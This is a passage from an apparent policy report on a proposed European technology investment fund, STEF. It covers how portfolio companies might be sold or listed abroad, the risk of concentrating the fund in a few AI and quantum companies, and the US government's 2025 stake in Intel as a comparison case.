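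A company can list its shares abroad without moving there. Newswav reports that IQM plans to list in the United States by merging with a special purpose acquisition company, a listed shell that has already raised money to buy a business. IQM's laboratories could stay in Finland. A relocation clause that treats every foreign listing as a departure would cut companies off from the deepest market for their shares.

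A trade sale, in which another company buys the whole business, is usually faster and often brings a higher price. The American company IonQ bought Britain's Oxford Ionics in 2025 for about $1.1 billion, almost all of it in IonQ shares. Design & Reuse describes the sale as part of a wider loss of European start-ups to American companies. If STEF had owned a stake, it would have received shares in an American competitor of the companies it was meant to support. STEF's contracts should therefore let it demand cash, or its rules should require it to sell such shares within a set time.

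A sale to another fund keeps the company independent and may keep it European-owned. But few EU venture funds could afford a stake of this size, so pension funds, insurers and national funds are more likely buyers, especially once the company is profitable.

If the best bidder is American, STEF could have the right to find a European buyer to match the offer. This works for a single block of shares but rarely for a whole company. To match a €20 billion bid itself, STEF would have to buy the 92.7% it did not own for €18.5 billion. The founding agreement should instead specify when the manager may accept the American offer. It could, for example, allow this if screening authorities approve the purchase and the buyer signs enforceable commitments on research and supply in Europe.

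A Chinese bidder would face more resistance from those authorities, and correcting a mistake after the sale can be disruptive. In September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order giving itself power over decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, carmakers faced shortages, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November. Security checks therefore need to come before the sale. STEF should also be able to accept a lower European bid when the authorities are likely to block a higher Chinese one, since it may never receive the higher price.

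### Too much money in a few companies

Because STEF makes large investments, it will hold a few dozen companies at most, and many of them could fail for the same reason. If ten quantum companies each have a 30% chance of success and succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about 3%. If all ten depend on the same market appearing, that chance could be as high as 70%. AI companies also share risks, such as losing access to chips or investors losing enthusiasm for the whole sector. If a third of a €50 billion fund is in AI and those shares lose 60% of their value, the fund loses €10 billion.

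Concentration risk is greatest at the beginning, when the fund is smallest. A €1 billion investment is 2% of a €50 billion fund but 10% of one that starts with €10 billion. STEF could limit its total investment in each company, including later rounds, to 5% of the money actually committed, and its investment in each technology to about 30%. If it started with €10 billion, its first investments would then be no larger than €500 million each. This would restrict what the fund could attempt early on, but it would also prevent the manager from sizing investments on the basis of commitments that may never come.

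### The US government's stake in Intel

In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy 433 million new Intel shares for $8.9 billion, giving it 9.9% of the chipmaker. The stake is close to the 9.1% in the STEF example, but Intel received no additional public money. The government funded the purchase with $5.7 billion in unpaid factory grants and $3.2 billion from a defence chip programme, both of which it had already awarded.

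The US government paid $20.47 a share for its Intel stake when the market price was about $24.80. It has no board seat and votes with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. Like a relocation clause, the warrant discourages Intel from selling that business, because a sale would let the government dilute the other shareholders.

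The investment did well at first. At the end of 2025 Intel shares were worth about $37 each, which made the government's stake worth $16 billion, 80% more than it had paid. About $1.9 billion of the $7.1 billion gain came from the initial discount, at the expense of the other shareholders. Private investors also put money in, but the evidence that the government's investment attracted them is mixed. The Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest $2 billion a few days before the government agreed to its own investment. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion afterwards, as part of a deal to develop chips with Intel. Both paid about $23 a share.

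The effect on production is less encouraging for a fund with industrial aims. The revised agreement dropped the construction milestones attached to Intel's factory grants, so the government gained shares but gave up a direct means of getting the factories built. As Gupta notes, promised German aid did not save Intel's Magdeburg plant. A passive 9.9% stake would not have saved it either. If STEF invests to get a factory or laboratory built in a particular place, it should release the money as construction advances.

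Intel also warned its investors that government ownership could hurt its business abroad, where it made 76% of its sales in 2024. A European AI company that sells to American agencies or banks could face the same problem if STEF owned shares in it. A passive stake would reduce that risk but would also give STEF less power to keep the company in Europe.

The US government may soon become a rival investor in quantum technology too. It plans to invest $2 billion in quantum computing companies in return for equity, according to the website tech-for-dev, citing CryptoBriefing. If American subsidiaries of European companies could apply, the strongest European companies might be able to choose between US and EU funding. STEF would then need control rights that those companies would accept.
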